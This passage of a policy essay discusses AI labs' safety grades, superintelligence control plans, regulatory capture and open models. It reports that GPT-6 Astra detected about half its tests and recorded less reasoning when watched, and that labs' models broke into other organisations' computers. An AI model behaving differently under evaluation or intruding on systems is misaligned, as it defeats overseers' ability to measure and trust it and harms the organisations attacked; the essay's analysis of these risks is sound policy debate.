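No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI at or beyond human level. A company's overall grade can be much higher. If all six areas count equally, a company with a B in five of them and a D in existential safety averages 2.67 out of 4, which is between a C and a B.

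The institute campaigns for a ban, so readers may suspect it of favouring harsh grades, though outside experts assign them. The grades are also a year old. Since then, OpenAI has introduced safety cases and Anthropic has let METR's evaluators work inside the company. But Anthropic has also dropped its promise to pause, and both companies' models have broken into other organisations' computers.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra show how hard it is to assess a model even with good access. Rodriguez reports that outside testers found Astra detected about half of its tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If a model detects half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be half the real one. Rodriguez says that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway.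 She also points to a 2025 clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

Jakub Pachocki and other researchers at the labs accept that the plans are incomplete. Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that its caution has cost it revenue. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei cites the company's delay of Mythos, its very strict filters on biology questions and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. These examples show that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but the plans still lack a method for controlling a superintelligence.

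Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that superintelligence will transform the world suddenly, also think the labs have been careless. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that known security methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how labs organise their safety work. A lab could act on this criticism immediately, whatever it believes about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor are cautiously optimistic that control methods can keep up with more capable agents if companies invest enough in them.

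### Whether the limits serve the leaders

Some critics object that the limits will mostly protect the companies proposing them, a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it listed its shares, can easily afford evaluators, government tests and a 60-to-90-day wait, while a smaller lab trying to catch up would face the same costs with far less money.

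A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be under 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $68 billion, but 5% of the $1 billion that a start-up such as AMI Labs has raised. However, Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and $50 million is just over 1% of what Anthropic spent on training in 2025. The wait could even help smaller competitors, because it would delay whoever built the most advanced model and give the others time to catch up. The power to block a model is more open to abuse, particularly if officials rely on the leading labs for advice on where to set the threshold.

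The charge is strongest for open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't withdraw such a model or make users keep its safeguards, so a rule requiring permanent safeguards would amount to a ban on open frontier models. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that the scaling of open models was going down "a very dangerous path". Supporters reply that open models prevent a few companies from controlling AI and let independent researchers study it. Open models also protect users from a sudden loss of access, like the one in June 2026 when the White House shut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

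Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but wrote in his July 2025 letter on superintelligence that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released. He doesn't think the industry needs a general slowdown. Burg and Jekielek report that President Trump prefers to let the companies regulate themselves. The best argument for that policy is that officials could easily write bad rules for a technology that changes every few months and then struggle to repeal them. Fist and colleagues share some of that worry, but still want the government to decide in advance when automated research becomes too dangerous. Amodei's answer to Trump is that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

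Others think the danger is too distant or vague to justify special limits. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that there is little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, and that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. It still calls for companies and governments to deal with criminals and states that misuse AI. Ball told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that superintelligence would very likely arrive within 20 years, but that a democratic government is meant to react to problems after the public notices them. That approach works if the first serious failure is small enough to recover from, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it would be.

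### If scaling falls short

The case for acting urgently depends most on whether scaling current methods can produce superintelligence. If it can't, a ban on superintelligence would prevent little for now, but it would also do little harm, because nobody would be close to breaking it. Plan A would be a much worse mistake, since governments would have built an inspection system and restricted research for years to delay something that wasn't coming. In a passage that readers of Astral Codex Ten discuss, Alexander accepts that if AI brings only "a few cool gee-whiz" innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters.

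Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would also apply to a superintelligence that came from a new method rather than from scaling, as long as developers still trained it without understanding its aims. If scaling failed, people would have more time to prepare but perhaps less warning, because no trend in computation would show when the new method was about to work.

Ball's argument assumes only that AI becomes good enough for competition to displace people, which could happen in banking or logistics long before any system met DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. The criticism of lab security already applies, because the labs' agents have broken into other companies. The charge of regulatory capture would be stronger if scaling failed, because the public would bear the burden of limits on a danger that had not appeared, while the largest companies kept whatever advantage the rules gave them.
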